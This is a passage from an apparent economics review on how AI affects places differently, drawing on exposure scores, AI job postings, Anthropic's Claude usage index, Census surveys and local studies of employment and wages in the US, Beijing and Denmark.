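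Exposure scores usually assume that an occupation or industry involves the same work everywhere. A lawyer in Manhattan who handles mergers gets the same score as one in a small town who handles divorces. And no score of this kind can show whether a place will gain or lose. In the example of the city and the town, suppose AI changes only the pay of professional and clerical workers, and all four groups earn the same at first. Average pay could then change in any of these ways:

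| Effect of AI on pay | City (score 0.39) | Town (score 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals +10%, clerks −10% | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Professionals −10%, clerks −10% | −6.5% | −3.5% |
| Professionals +10%, clerks −20% | −1.0% | −1.0% |

The city gains more than the town in the first case, loses more in the second and does as badly as the town in the third, even though the exposure scores are the same in all three. The Indeed Hiring Lab therefore says it is unclear whether exposure will be good or bad for a community on balance.

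The harm from losing a job also depends on how easily someone can find another. Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are better placed than the typical worker to change jobs. About 6.1 million workers combine high exposure with a low capacity to adapt. Most do clerical or administrative work, and about 86 per cent are women. They are concentrated in smaller metropolitan areas, especially university towns and mid-sized cities in the Midwest and the Mountain West. Job losses would therefore not necessarily do the most harm in the places with the highest exposure.

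### Will AI strengthen big cities or weaken them?

Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026), a consultancy briefing, predicts that AI will strengthen major cities. These cities have the professional-services firms that can use AI most and the skilled workers to use it profitably, while industrial and rural areas often lack both. That advantage for cities would continue the pattern Eckert and colleagues found for computers, from which large business-service firms in dense cities gained most. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* adds that digital industries tend to be winner-take-most, so even freely available AI software may not spread the work of building AI to new places.

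People in exposed jobs may also still need to meet in person. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that exposed jobs such as algorithm engineer and financial analyst cluster in the city's core districts, and that this clustering strengthened between 2018 and 2024. The study attributes this to the value of face-to-face contact, but its data cover only the first years of generative AI, which is too early to show whether AI makes such contact less important.

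Goff predicts the opposite. Since Alfred Marshall in 1890, economists have counted learning from other people among the main advantages of a big city. The telephone and the internet made it easier to reach someone who knows the answer, but they still required a person with the knowledge and the time to reply. AI can supply the answer without that person. Goff points to the customer-support study, in which novices learned from software what they might otherwise have picked up from experienced colleagues. At Alibaba, 84 per cent of the company's official agents worked entirely from home, so they could get help from software but not from a colleague at the next desk.

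Theory supports part of this argument. In the model in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025), economic activity spreads out if knowledge from everywhere comes to matter more for innovation than knowledge from nearby. Autor and Thompson expect a similar benefit for rural areas that struggle to attract medical specialists, because nurses there could use AI to make difficult diagnoses.

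Output per person rises with city population to the power β, and typical estimates of β lie between 0.05 and 0.10. Goff predicts that β will fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. If β fell from 0.08 to 0.07, a city ten times as large as another would go from producing 20 per cent more per person to producing 17.5 per cent more. A change that small would be hard to detect because estimates of β depend heavily on where researchers draw city boundaries, so Goff asks them to use the same method in both years. Goff also accepts that AI might concentrate activity instead, or that other forces might outweigh its effect.

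AI may not erode the advantage of large cities. Large American cities kept pulling ahead even though Victorian writers expected the railway and the telegraph to make cities obsolete, and *The Death of Distance* (Cairncross 1997) made a similar case for telecommunications. People in cities also do more for each other than pass on existing knowledge. Goff cites a study of 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications in which remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams that worked in one place. If AI mostly spreads what experts already know, San Francisco could lose its advantage in training new workers but remain better at invention.

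Autor and Thompson's distinction between expert and inexpert tasks suggests another way to tell the two futures apart. If AI takes over the inexpert part of a city lawyer's work, the remaining work needs more expertise, and firms may keep paying city wages and rents for it. If AI takes over the expert part, less specialized people in cheaper places could do the rest. High pay in expensive cities would then give employers there more reason to replace lawyers, as it did with clerks in the model by Eeckhout and colleagues.

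Goff proposes a more direct test. Young workers have tended to gain the most from working in big cities, perhaps because they have the most to learn from the people around them. If AI is replacing this learning, the extra pay that young workers get in big cities should shrink most in the industries most exposed to AI. Goff does not know of anyone who has run this test yet.

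## Where AI is built and used: job postings, chat records and surveys

A city can gain from AI by building it or by using it. AI companies bring well-paid engineers to the places where they hire, while anyone with an internet connection can use their products. In the United States, jobs building AI are still concentrated in a few large metropolitan areas, especially San Francisco and San Jose. AI use also varies between states, but the gaps have narrowed.

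### Where the AI jobs are

The Bay Area has 13 per cent of all American job postings related to AI, according to Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). Brookings scored 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of AI talent, innovation and adoption, and San Francisco and San Jose dominated all three. Another 28 areas were strong in all three but less dominant. They include New York, Washington, Chicago and Austin, according to Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025). Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* reports that these 30 areas together had 67 per cent of the AI postings in the areas studied.

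It is hard to tell whether AI jobs are becoming less concentrated. In an earlier Brookings count, covering the year to July 2023, nearly a quarter of postings for generative AI jobs were in the Bay Area, and over 60 per cent were in ten metropolitan areas. The Bay Area's share is much lower in the 2025 report, but the two figures are not comparable because that report covers all AI jobs. Brookings describes the recent spread beyond the main centres as modest.

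State figures also suggest a slow spread. *AI careers spread across the US, outgrowing traditional tech hubs* summarizes a study of AI jobs between 2018 and 2023. Texas's share of the national total rose from 6 per cent to over 8, Florida's from 2 to 4, and that of 12 Midwestern states from 10 to 13. The combined share of New York and New Jersey fell from about 12 per cent to 11. But AI jobs were still a much smaller part of all jobs in the states that gained. A state's share of AI jobs can also rise because it is gaining jobs of every kind faster than the rest of the country, even if it isn't becoming more specialized in AI.

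The share of a place's own postings that mention AI is a better measure of specialization. It was 15 per cent in Silicon Valley, 7.5 per cent in San Francisco and 5 per cent in Seattle, according to *AI Places*, a guide from Lightcast, which sells labour-market data. Lightcast also compared these postings with the skills workers list. Rochester, New York, and Gainesville, Florida, have more AI talent than average but less demand for it, while Jackson, Mississippi, and Montgomery, Alabama, have the reverse. Graduates with AI skills may therefore have to leave Rochester to use them, like the software workers in Moretti's example who leave Phoenix for San Jose.

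Leading AI companies were even more concentrated. Forbes magazine's 2023 list of 50 promising AI companies included 43 American ones, all in four states, according to Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023).

Job postings measure the building of AI only roughly. An advertisement that mentions AI may be for a researcher who will train new models or for an accountant who will use existing ones. As more ordinary jobs require AI skills, counts of AI postings will increasingly measure use, and the postings could spread to more places even if research stays in San Francisco. Brookings already identifies 79 metropolitan areas, which it calls "Nascent Adopters", where businesses have begun to adopt AI although the areas tend to lag in talent and innovation.

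### One company's records of use

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on where people use it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced a usage index for comparing places of different sizes:

usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age people

A state's index is its share of American Claude use divided by its share of the country's working-age people, so a state with equal shares scores 1. In August 2025 California had 25.3 per cent of use and about 12 per cent of working-age people, which gave it an index of 2.13. The District of Columbia scored highest, at 3.82, followed by Utah at 3.78. New York scored 1.58 and Minnesota 0.77. The lowest quarter of states, which included Alabama, Iowa and South Carolina, scored between 0.21 and 0.42.

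Small states' scores are imprecise. Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations worldwide, but only 430 came from Vermont, so a few heavy users could have changed its score. Commuters may inflate the District of Columbia's score, because people who live in Maryland or Virginia and use Claude at their offices in Washington could add to the District's use without adding to its working-age population.

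People in richer US states use Claude more. A state with 1 per cent higher output per person had about 1.8 per cent higher use, but income explained less than half of the variation between states. The mix of jobs seems to matter more. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation. Requests also reflect local industries. Compared with other Americans, people in Washington, DC ask for more help editing documents, and people in Hawaii make twice as many tourism-related requests, according to Anthropic's summary of the 2025 data.

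This resembles the early spread of PCs, which businesses adopted fastest in cities with many graduates. But the index may exaggerate the lead of places with many programmers, because Claude is especially popular for coding. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website and app, in February 2026. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, about 30 per cent of respondents worked in those occupations, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Use of a chatbot mainly for homework or recipes could be concentrated in quite different places.

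### States converge, countries do not

Between August and November 2025, use became more even across American states, with the Gini coefficient of the index falling from 0.37 to 0.32. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the gaps had continued to narrow, but more slowly. The table shows the share of use that came from the places that used Claude most. The shares are adjusted for population, so California does not count for more than Wyoming just because it has more people.

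| Share of population-adjusted use | In 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest-use states | 30% (August) | 24% |
| Ten highest-use states | 40% (November) | 38% |
| Twenty highest-use countries | 45% | 48% |

If use were equal across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, any ten of them would have about 20 per cent. The leading ten still had nearly twice that share.

In January, Anthropic estimated that use per person would be roughly equal across states within two to five years. The estimate comes from a simple model of how each state's index changes:

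ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months ago)

When β is below 1, every state moves towards an index of 1. A direct comparison of August with November gave a β of 0.77. At that rate, a state with an index of 2 would fall to 1.71 in three months. In a little over two years it would reach 1.07, having closed 90 per cent of the gap in logarithms.

Part of that apparent convergence could be chance. If a state happened to score too high in August, it would probably score lower in November even if nobody there had changed how they used Claude. To reduce this problem, Anthropic used each state's mix of occupations as an instrument for its August score, because the mix predicts use but does not depend on which conversations were in the sample. This raised β to between 0.86 and 0.89, which implies that convergence would take four to five years. These estimates were too imprecise to rule out much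 slower convergence. When Anthropic updated its calculations with the February data, the estimate rose to five to nine years.

The model also assumes that all states will eventually reach the same level of use. That is doubtful if programmers and other office workers use Claude much more than cooks and truck drivers do, because states will continue to have different mixes of jobs. The gaps between states could then stop narrowing well before they close.

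Some of the narrowing may come from a shift towards uses of Claude that the index does not count. Appel and colleagues' data include locations only for conversations on Claude.ai, not for requests that software sends to Claude through its programming interface, or API. Programmers have been moving their work to the API, often by using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 per cent in the API. If many of the programmers who moved live in California and Washington, those states would appear to lose some of their lead even if their total use of Claude had grown as fast as other states'.

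Countries have not converged. In August 2025, the usage index, measured against the world's working-age population, was 7.00 for Israel and 4.57 for Singapore. The United States scored 3.62, the United Kingdom 2.67, France 1.94 and Germany 1.84, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20. Income explains about 71 per cent of the variation between countries, far more than it does between American states. A country with twice the output per working-age person had about 60 per cent more use per person.

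Anthropic found no clear change in these gaps between countries from August to November, and by February they had widened slightly. The narrowing of gaps between American states is a poor guide to what will happen between rich and poor countries. The states share a language, a currency and mostly good internet access, whereas countries differ in all of these, as well as in income, regulation and the kinds of work people do.

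The June 2026 report is mainly about when people use Claude, what they produce with it and what they expect from AI. Its main text gives no new figures for the gaps between states or countries, so the February figures are still the latest in Anthropic's reports.

### What businesses say

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks roughly 1.2 million businesses about their operations, including whether they use AI. Because it covers every AI product, it is a useful check on Anthropic's data. But firms answer yes or no, so the survey cannot measure how much they use AI. If a town has one bank with 900 employees and nine shops with ten each, and only the bank uses AI, the town's adoption rate is 10 per cent whether three of the bank's employees use it or all 900 do.

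The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on the wording of the survey question. The question originally covered only AI used in producing goods or services. By that measure, use rose from 3.7 per cent of firms in autumn 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024, according to Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024). In November 2025 the Census Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of firms said they used AI in early 2026, about twice the share at the end of 2025 under the old wording. Most of that jump is probably due to the new question.

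Use has also grown since the change. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.7 per cent in January 2026 to 21.7 per cent in July, according to calculations from the survey by the office-space company WeWork, reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). Larger firms and firms in information and finance are more likely to use AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Eckert and colleagues found that large firms in these industries also accounted for much of the faster wage growth in dense cities during the computer era.

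Businesses in the District of Columbia, Arizona and Colorado reported the most AI use in the first half of 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*). Colorado and the District were already among the leaders in early 2024. Both also had high Claude use in August 2025, when Colorado ranked eighth, but Arizona was in the lower half of states. Arizona may have caught up by 2026, or many of its firms may use AI lightly or use AI from companies other than Anthropic.

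Small differences between states in the Census data mean little. Poleg warns in *Business AI use by state* that sampling error limits precise comparisons and that the Census Bureau suppresses some states' figures. For metropolitan areas, the University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) puts San Francisco, Boston and Seattle among those with higher rates. It also finds that businesses in emerging areas are catching up, although its data appear to end in 2024.

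The gaps between places seem smaller in the share of firms that use AI than in how much people use it. The Minneapolis Fed found that about 18 per cent of firms in its district (Minnesota, Montana, the Dakotas and parts of Wisconsin and Michigan) used AI, close to the national rate of 20 per cent. But in August 2025, Minnesota's Claude use per person was 23 per cent below the national average, and North Dakota's was less than half the average. Claude's popularity with programmers may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a firm counts as using AI even if only one employee does, while the measure of Claude use rises with every conversation.

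### What workers say

Surveys of workers can capture AI use that employers do not know about. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative American survey conducted in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, picked the ones they regularly did, and said which of those they used generative AI for.

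Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI for many tasks, but in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. People with nearly identical jobs therefore often differ in whether they use it, which makes it hard to estimate local AI use from local jobs. Suppose 40 per cent of accountants nationally use AI, but the rate is 60 per cent in Seattle and 20 per cent in a small town. A map based on the national rate would give accountants in both places the same score.

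Exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in actual AI use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills or face rules about privacy and compliance. Places with a lot of clerical work may therefore use AI less than exposure maps indicate, at least for now.

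The survey also casts doubt on what chat records reveal about work. Bick and colleagues compared their results with task data from Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Software classifies chats by their text, usually without data on the user's job, so it may classify a lawyer's request for help with a contract as an editor's work. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations fell into the category "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that officially include this task.

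Misclassification of this kind does not affect the total number of conversations in a state, so it does not change the gaps between states in Claude use per person. But it makes claims about which of a state's workers use AI, and for what, less reliable. Workers' own reports depend on memory and honesty, and they count someone who used AI once for a task the same as someone who uses it all day.

### Faster than computers?

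AI has spread much faster than PCs did. Appel and colleagues point out that the first mass-market PC appeared in 1981, but most American homes did not have one for another 20 years. AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. In 2025, 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. People can use AI by typing or speaking on computers and phones they already own, while a business that wanted PCs in 1985 had to buy the machines and teach its staff to use them.

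Anthropic also argues that AI is spreading between places unusually fast, but it compares the use of AI with hiring for earlier technologies. In January it described convergence within two to five years as roughly ten times as fast as the spread of important twentieth-century technologies, which took about 50 years. The revised estimate of five to nine years would still be roughly five to ten times as fast. The 50 years come from research on how long hiring for a new technology takes to spread across the country. Use of a technology can spread much faster than the jobs of people who specialize in it, so the 50 years should be compared with the spread of AI jobs, which Brookings finds modest.

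The absolute gap in AI use between places can also grow while the relative gap shrinks. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers in a city use AI, compared with 5 in a town, and a few years later the figures are 60 and 30. The city's rate was four times the town's and is now twice, so an index like Anthropic's would show convergence. Yet the difference has grown from 15 workers per 100 to 30. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when San Francisco's lead over Hickory in PCs per employee grew while PCs became common across the country. Which gap matters more depends on how AI affects pay. If each additional user per 100 workers raises average pay by the same amount everywhere, the absolute gap is the one that affects inequality between places.

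### Why equal use might not bring equal gains

People in different places use AI for different things. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude.ai conversations about personal matters rose from 35 to 42 per cent, partly because more casual users signed up. The average wage associated with the tasks people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. If states with low use are catching up mainly because people there ask about sports and home repairs, the catch-up is unlikely to raise wages there.

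Some evidence suggests that places differ in how much they use AI for work. In the January data, work tended to make up a larger share of Claude use in states that used Claude more. If two states used Claude equally, but half of the conversations in one were about work and 40 per cent in the other, the first would have 25 per cent more work use. Personal use is more common in higher-income countries, and coursework is more common in lower-income ones. According to Anthropic, Microsoft found a similar pattern for leisure and school.

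Conversations also differ in how much AI they use. In its June report, Anthropic measured work conversations in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. Users in the best-paid group also sent more messages, which suggests they were working with the AI on longer tasks rather than simply handing the work over. A place with many highly paid professionals may therefore get more work out of the same number of conversations.

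Early adopters may also benefit from experience. In February, people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of tasks, and about 4 when it also accounted for country, model and type of use. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded. People who found Claude useless may have stopped using it before six months, which would make experience look more valuable than it is.

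Even if experience accounts for all 4 points, it would not create a large gap between places. If 70 per cent of users in a city were experienced, compared with 40 per cent in a town, the city's success rate would be only 1.2 points higher, and the town's users would gain experience over time. Experience would matter more if it also led people to attempt more valuable work. Longer-standing users do bring tasks that require more education, but that may be because of the kind of people who signed up early.

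Employers and local conditions also affect who benefits. Business use of the internet spread widely in the late 1990s, but Forman and colleagues found substantial wage gains in only a few counties. Even with equal use across places, AI could likewise benefit large, educated cities more if they have more firms that can reorganize their work around it.

Finally, money flows from the places that use AI to the places that build it. When an accounting firm in Ohio subscribes to Claude or ChatGPT, some of the benefit stays in Ohio as faster work or lower costs, but much of the subscription becomes revenue for a company in San Francisco. Part of that revenue pays for chips and data centres elsewhere, and part goes to local engineers and to shareholders around the world. As more places use AI, this income could make the Bay Area richer relative to the rest of the country, even if every state used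 AI to the same extent and equally well.

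## Wages and jobs where AI has spread: the local studies

Most estimates of how AI has affected local jobs and pay end in 2020 or 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and cover older kinds of AI, such as software that recognizes speech or finds patterns in sales data. The local evidence on generative AI consists mainly of a study of job advertisements in Beijing and some American records of unemployment and hiring. Data on companies and young workers give a better idea of how large the local effects could become.

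### Before ChatGPT

No official statistics recorded which American towns used AI in the 2000s, so Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, counted the workers needed to run it. They listed 54 software tools used for machine learning and data work, found the occupations whose job advertisements often require them, and narrowed these down to 19, including data scientists, software developers and statisticians. They measured a commuting zone's AI adoption as the number of these jobs it added over a decade, divided by its total jobs in 2000. The average was 0.4 per cent, equivalent to 400 more AI-related jobs in a zone that started with 100,000 jobs.

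A local boom could lead firms to hire data scientists and other workers at the same time, which would hide any job losses from AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore used a shift-share instrument that combines each zone's industries in 1980 with the national growth of AI-related jobs in each industry. They compared 722 zones over 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. They estimate that one extra AI-related job per 100 initial jobs cut the share of the population in work by 1.6 percentage points relative to other zones, which implies a loss of 0.6 points in a zone with average adoption.

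Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the 19 occupations cover nearly all computing and mathematical work, and that AI may be built in one place and used in another. Huang instead used a 2021 Census Bureau survey that asked firms about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-guided vehicles. A zone's exposure is the share of firms using these technologies in each industry, averaged across industries and weighted by the zone's industry mix in 2010. The instrument uses adoption rates from the European Union and the zone's industry mix in 1990.

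Huang compared a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment rate fell by 1.25 percentage points more in the more exposed zone, and average annual pay grew 3 per cent less. The estimate for annual pay is only marginally significant, and the estimate for hourly pay is not significant. Exposure did not predict changes in jobs or pay between 1980 and 2010, so the exposed zones were probably not already in decline.

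Most of the job losses fell on people without degrees. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found the largest losses among production workers and people without a bachelor's degree, while employment grew in the best-paid tenth of jobs and in science and engineering. Huang estimates that employment fell most among people whose education ended with high school and hardly changed among college graduates. It also fell in factories and in services such as shops and restaurants, and among people under 26 or over 45.

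Computers had also eliminated many middle-paid jobs held by less educated workers. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson could not establish that computers reduced total employment in a place, while both AI studies find that employment fell in places more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed places.

Both studies control for each zone's initial population, education and routine work, and for its exposure to robots and Chinese imports, so they estimate how a zone exposed to AI did compared with otherwise similar zones. The results do not mean that San Francisco, one of the most exposed places, fell behind the average American town.

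### Effects that look too large

Both estimates are surprisingly large for the AI of the time. One standard deviation of Huang's exposure measure is only 1.3 firms in every thousand, averaged over the five technologies, but it is associated with job losses for almost 1 in every 100 working-age people. If half the population has a job, the estimate by Bonfiglioli and colleagues implies that each new AI-related job reduces total local employment by about three jobs. Large employers may account for much of the adoption, and each lost job can lead to others nearby, but the estimates probably also include the effects of other changes in the same industries, such as the spread of ordinary software.

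Bonfiglioli and colleagues' results held when they controlled for other information technology and when they counted only data scientists as AI workers. But an extra AI-related job per 100 goes with a fall of 1.6 points in the employment rate when they use the instrument, and only 0.24 points when they don't. They attribute the difference to local booms that raise AI adoption and employment together. Another possibility is that zones with these industries in 1980 had other problems after 2000 that the controls miss.

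Huang's measure also combines self-guided vehicles, which move goods around factories and warehouses, with software that processes language. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for separating the two kinds of technology. They calculate a region's exposure to automation from its industries and their use of robots or similar machines, and its exposure to AI from its occupations. This allows each to have a different effect in cities and in the countryside. They expect automation to reduce employment more in rural regions, where laid-off workers have fewer other employers to try, and AI exposure to be highest in cities.

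In their figures, automation lowers employment and wages while AI exposure raises wages, so the two effects would partly cancel out in a single measure of "technology". However, they describe their 120 regions as an "illustrative calibration" and do not name a country, so the figures demonstrate a method and are not evidence about any real place.

Even if Huang's local estimates are right, AI could have raised employment in the country as a whole. In Huang's model, firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which then does some tasks more cheaply than people. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 27 per cent, which Huang considers relatively optimistic, one more adopter per thousand firms raises the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points and wages by about 1 per cent. This happens because cheaper production raises incomes across the country, and people spend part of the gain on work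 that AI cannot do. The most exposed zones still do worse than the rest. If the savings are small, AI replaces workers without raising incomes much. In Huang's least favourable case, the same increase in adoption lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.8 per cent.

### Five million job advertisements in Beijing

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* uses 4,995,615 job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Software matched each advertisement to one of the 1,605 occupations in China's official list, and experts checked 500 of the matches and judged more than 93 per cent correct. Five language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, each rated every occupation's exposure to generative AI five times. The researchers averaged the 25 ratings for each occupation, which reduces the effect of any one model's errors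 but not of errors that all five share. A neighbourhood's exposure depends on the occupations that employers there advertise.

In the most exposed neighbourhoods, the share of advertisements for highly skilled jobs rose sharply after 2021, but the wages offered for those jobs fell. Average posted pay in these neighbourhoods dropped to 13,673 yuan a month after ChatGPT's release, while it held fairly steady in the least exposed ones. The researchers call this a "high-skill trap" and say that exposed neighbourhoods kept attracting skilled workers. But the advertisements show only the education that employers asked for, not who took the jobs or whether anyone moved to Beijing for them.

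The researchers estimated the effect of generative AI by comparing posted wages in 2020–2022 with those in 2023–2024 across 1,383 neighbourhoods with different levels of exposure in 2018. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, posted wages fell by about 13 per cent relative to other neighbourhoods. Only two of 500 random shuffles of the exposure scores produced a more extreme result, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

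Beijing's employers faced other shocks in these years. The government tightened its regulation of technology companies from 2021, the pandemic disrupted business until 2023, and the property market declined from 2022. When the researchers controlled for each neighbourhood's 2018 share of job advertisements in the industries most affected, the estimated fall in wages grew slightly, to 14 per cent. This is useful evidence that the pandemic and the property slump do not explain the fall. The evidence is weaker for ruling out regulation, because the control does not distinguish software and information technology employers targeted by the new rules from those that were not.

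The timing is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Wage trends did not differ significantly between more and less exposed neighbourhoods from 2020 to 2022, but the test is too imprecise to rule out that wages in exposed neighbourhoods had already fallen by 20 log points relative to others, which is more than the effect attributed to AI. The estimated loss was largest in 2023, at 17.5 per cent. By 2024 it had shrunk to about 10 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, although AI had improved and spread.

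The researchers also tried an instrument that predicts exposure from each neighbourhood's industries in 2018. It implies a fall of 44 log points, almost three times the main estimate. But wages in neighbourhoods with high predicted exposure were already on a different trend before ChatGPT, and the researchers advise caution about this result.

### What posted wages leave out

Advertised wages are offers to new employees, so they are weak evidence of what people who already have jobs are paid. The average can also fall without any employer cutting pay. Suppose firms in a neighbourhood advertise ten senior jobs at 30,000 yuan a month and ten junior ones at 12,000, for an average of 21,000. If they then advertise only five senior jobs, the average falls to 18,000. This is a 14 per cent drop, the same as the study's estimate, though the pay for each job is unchanged. The rise in educational requirements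 suggests that the mix of jobs did not shift towards less skilled work, but it could still have shifted towards junior posts or lower-paying companies.

A change in the mix of jobs is even more plausible because the study compares neighbourhoods within one city. A Beijing programmer offered 14 per cent less in one district can often take a job in the next without moving home, which should keep pay for the same work fairly similar across the city. The study is therefore better evidence about where different jobs are than about whether AI makes one city poorer than another.

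The researchers propose two reasons for the fall in wages. AI may let less skilled people do work that used to require scarce skills, and too many educated workers may be competing for the same jobs. Both explanations fit the correlations. In job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, greater exposure to AI is associated with higher pay where employers ask for little education and lower pay where they ask for a master's degree. But when the researchers tested the two explanations by comparing wages before and after ChatGPT, neither result was statistically significant. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the theory of skill-biased change no longer holds.

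### California and other states

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) compares claims for unemployment benefits with the AI exposure of the claimants' occupations. UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) reports that by May 2026 there had been no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed jobs, but that claims had risen among graduates in those jobs, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claims had not risen in the same way among graduates in less exposed jobs, which makes a general slump in hiring graduates a less likely cause.

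According to The Next Web (2026), the claims data miss gig workers, the self-employed and anyone who does not file a claim, and nobody verifies the job titles that claimants give. The data also miss people who have never had a job, since claimants normally need a work history. The researchers say the data cannot prove that AI caused any particular layoff.

The Bay Area has the country's largest cluster of AI jobs, yet it is the only region of California that has lost jobs overall since 2022. Employment there fell by 0.4 per cent, according to Public Policy Institute of California figures reported in HCAMag's *Is California a preview of what AI does*. Jobs in the state's information sector, which includes Hollywood as well as technology companies, fell by 17 per cent between mid-2022 and February 2026. AI may have contributed, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic,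 and cutting back afterwards would have reduced employment in the Bay Area.

Across the country, the Indeed Hiring Lab finds somewhat fewer job postings in metropolitan areas that are highly exposed to AI. This simple comparison does not separate AI from other reasons employers in San Jose or Seattle might be hiring less.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) estimates the risk of unemployment by occupation and place, and finds that it began to rise for exposed workers in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In a summary of the study, Nemecek writes that after the release the risk levelled off in most states instead of accelerating. The study also uses more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles of recent graduates to show that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to enter exposed jobs, and took longer to find them. A researcher who only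 compared the years before and after November 2022 could therefore blame ChatGPT for a decline that began months earlier.

By contrast, *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau paper based on hiring records, finds that in industries exposed to AI, hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. It attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment to changes in monetary policy, but finds no evidence that these changes explain the sudden drop in hiring. The two studies measure different things, and hiring can fall sharply without a matching jump in unemployment if employers keep their existing staff.

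### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare employment by age and occupation. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

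Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across all occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay did not change noticeably. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising in those where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

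Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their data partly reconcile the studies that conflict on timing. Exposed occupations declined relative to others before ChatGPT, but by November 2022 they had only returned to about their relative position before the pandemic. The later decline took them below that position and continued long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry does not fully explain it.

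Atkinson, an economist at the Dallas Fed, calculates that if all the employment lost among young, highly exposed workers since November 2022 had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The effect could be larger in places with many such workers. Bagnoli (2026) finds that employment in exposed jobs declined by similar amounts in the United States and the European Union, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. In Europe, the decline was more closely associated with entry-level jobs.

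### Danish firms that adopted AI

Danish data show which firms use AI, whereas exposure measures show only which firms could use it. Denmark's statistical office asked firms about AI every year from 2022, and the country's payroll register records every wage payment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They projected each firm's employment from its earlier growth, then compared how far adopters and non-adopters in the same industry departed from those projections.

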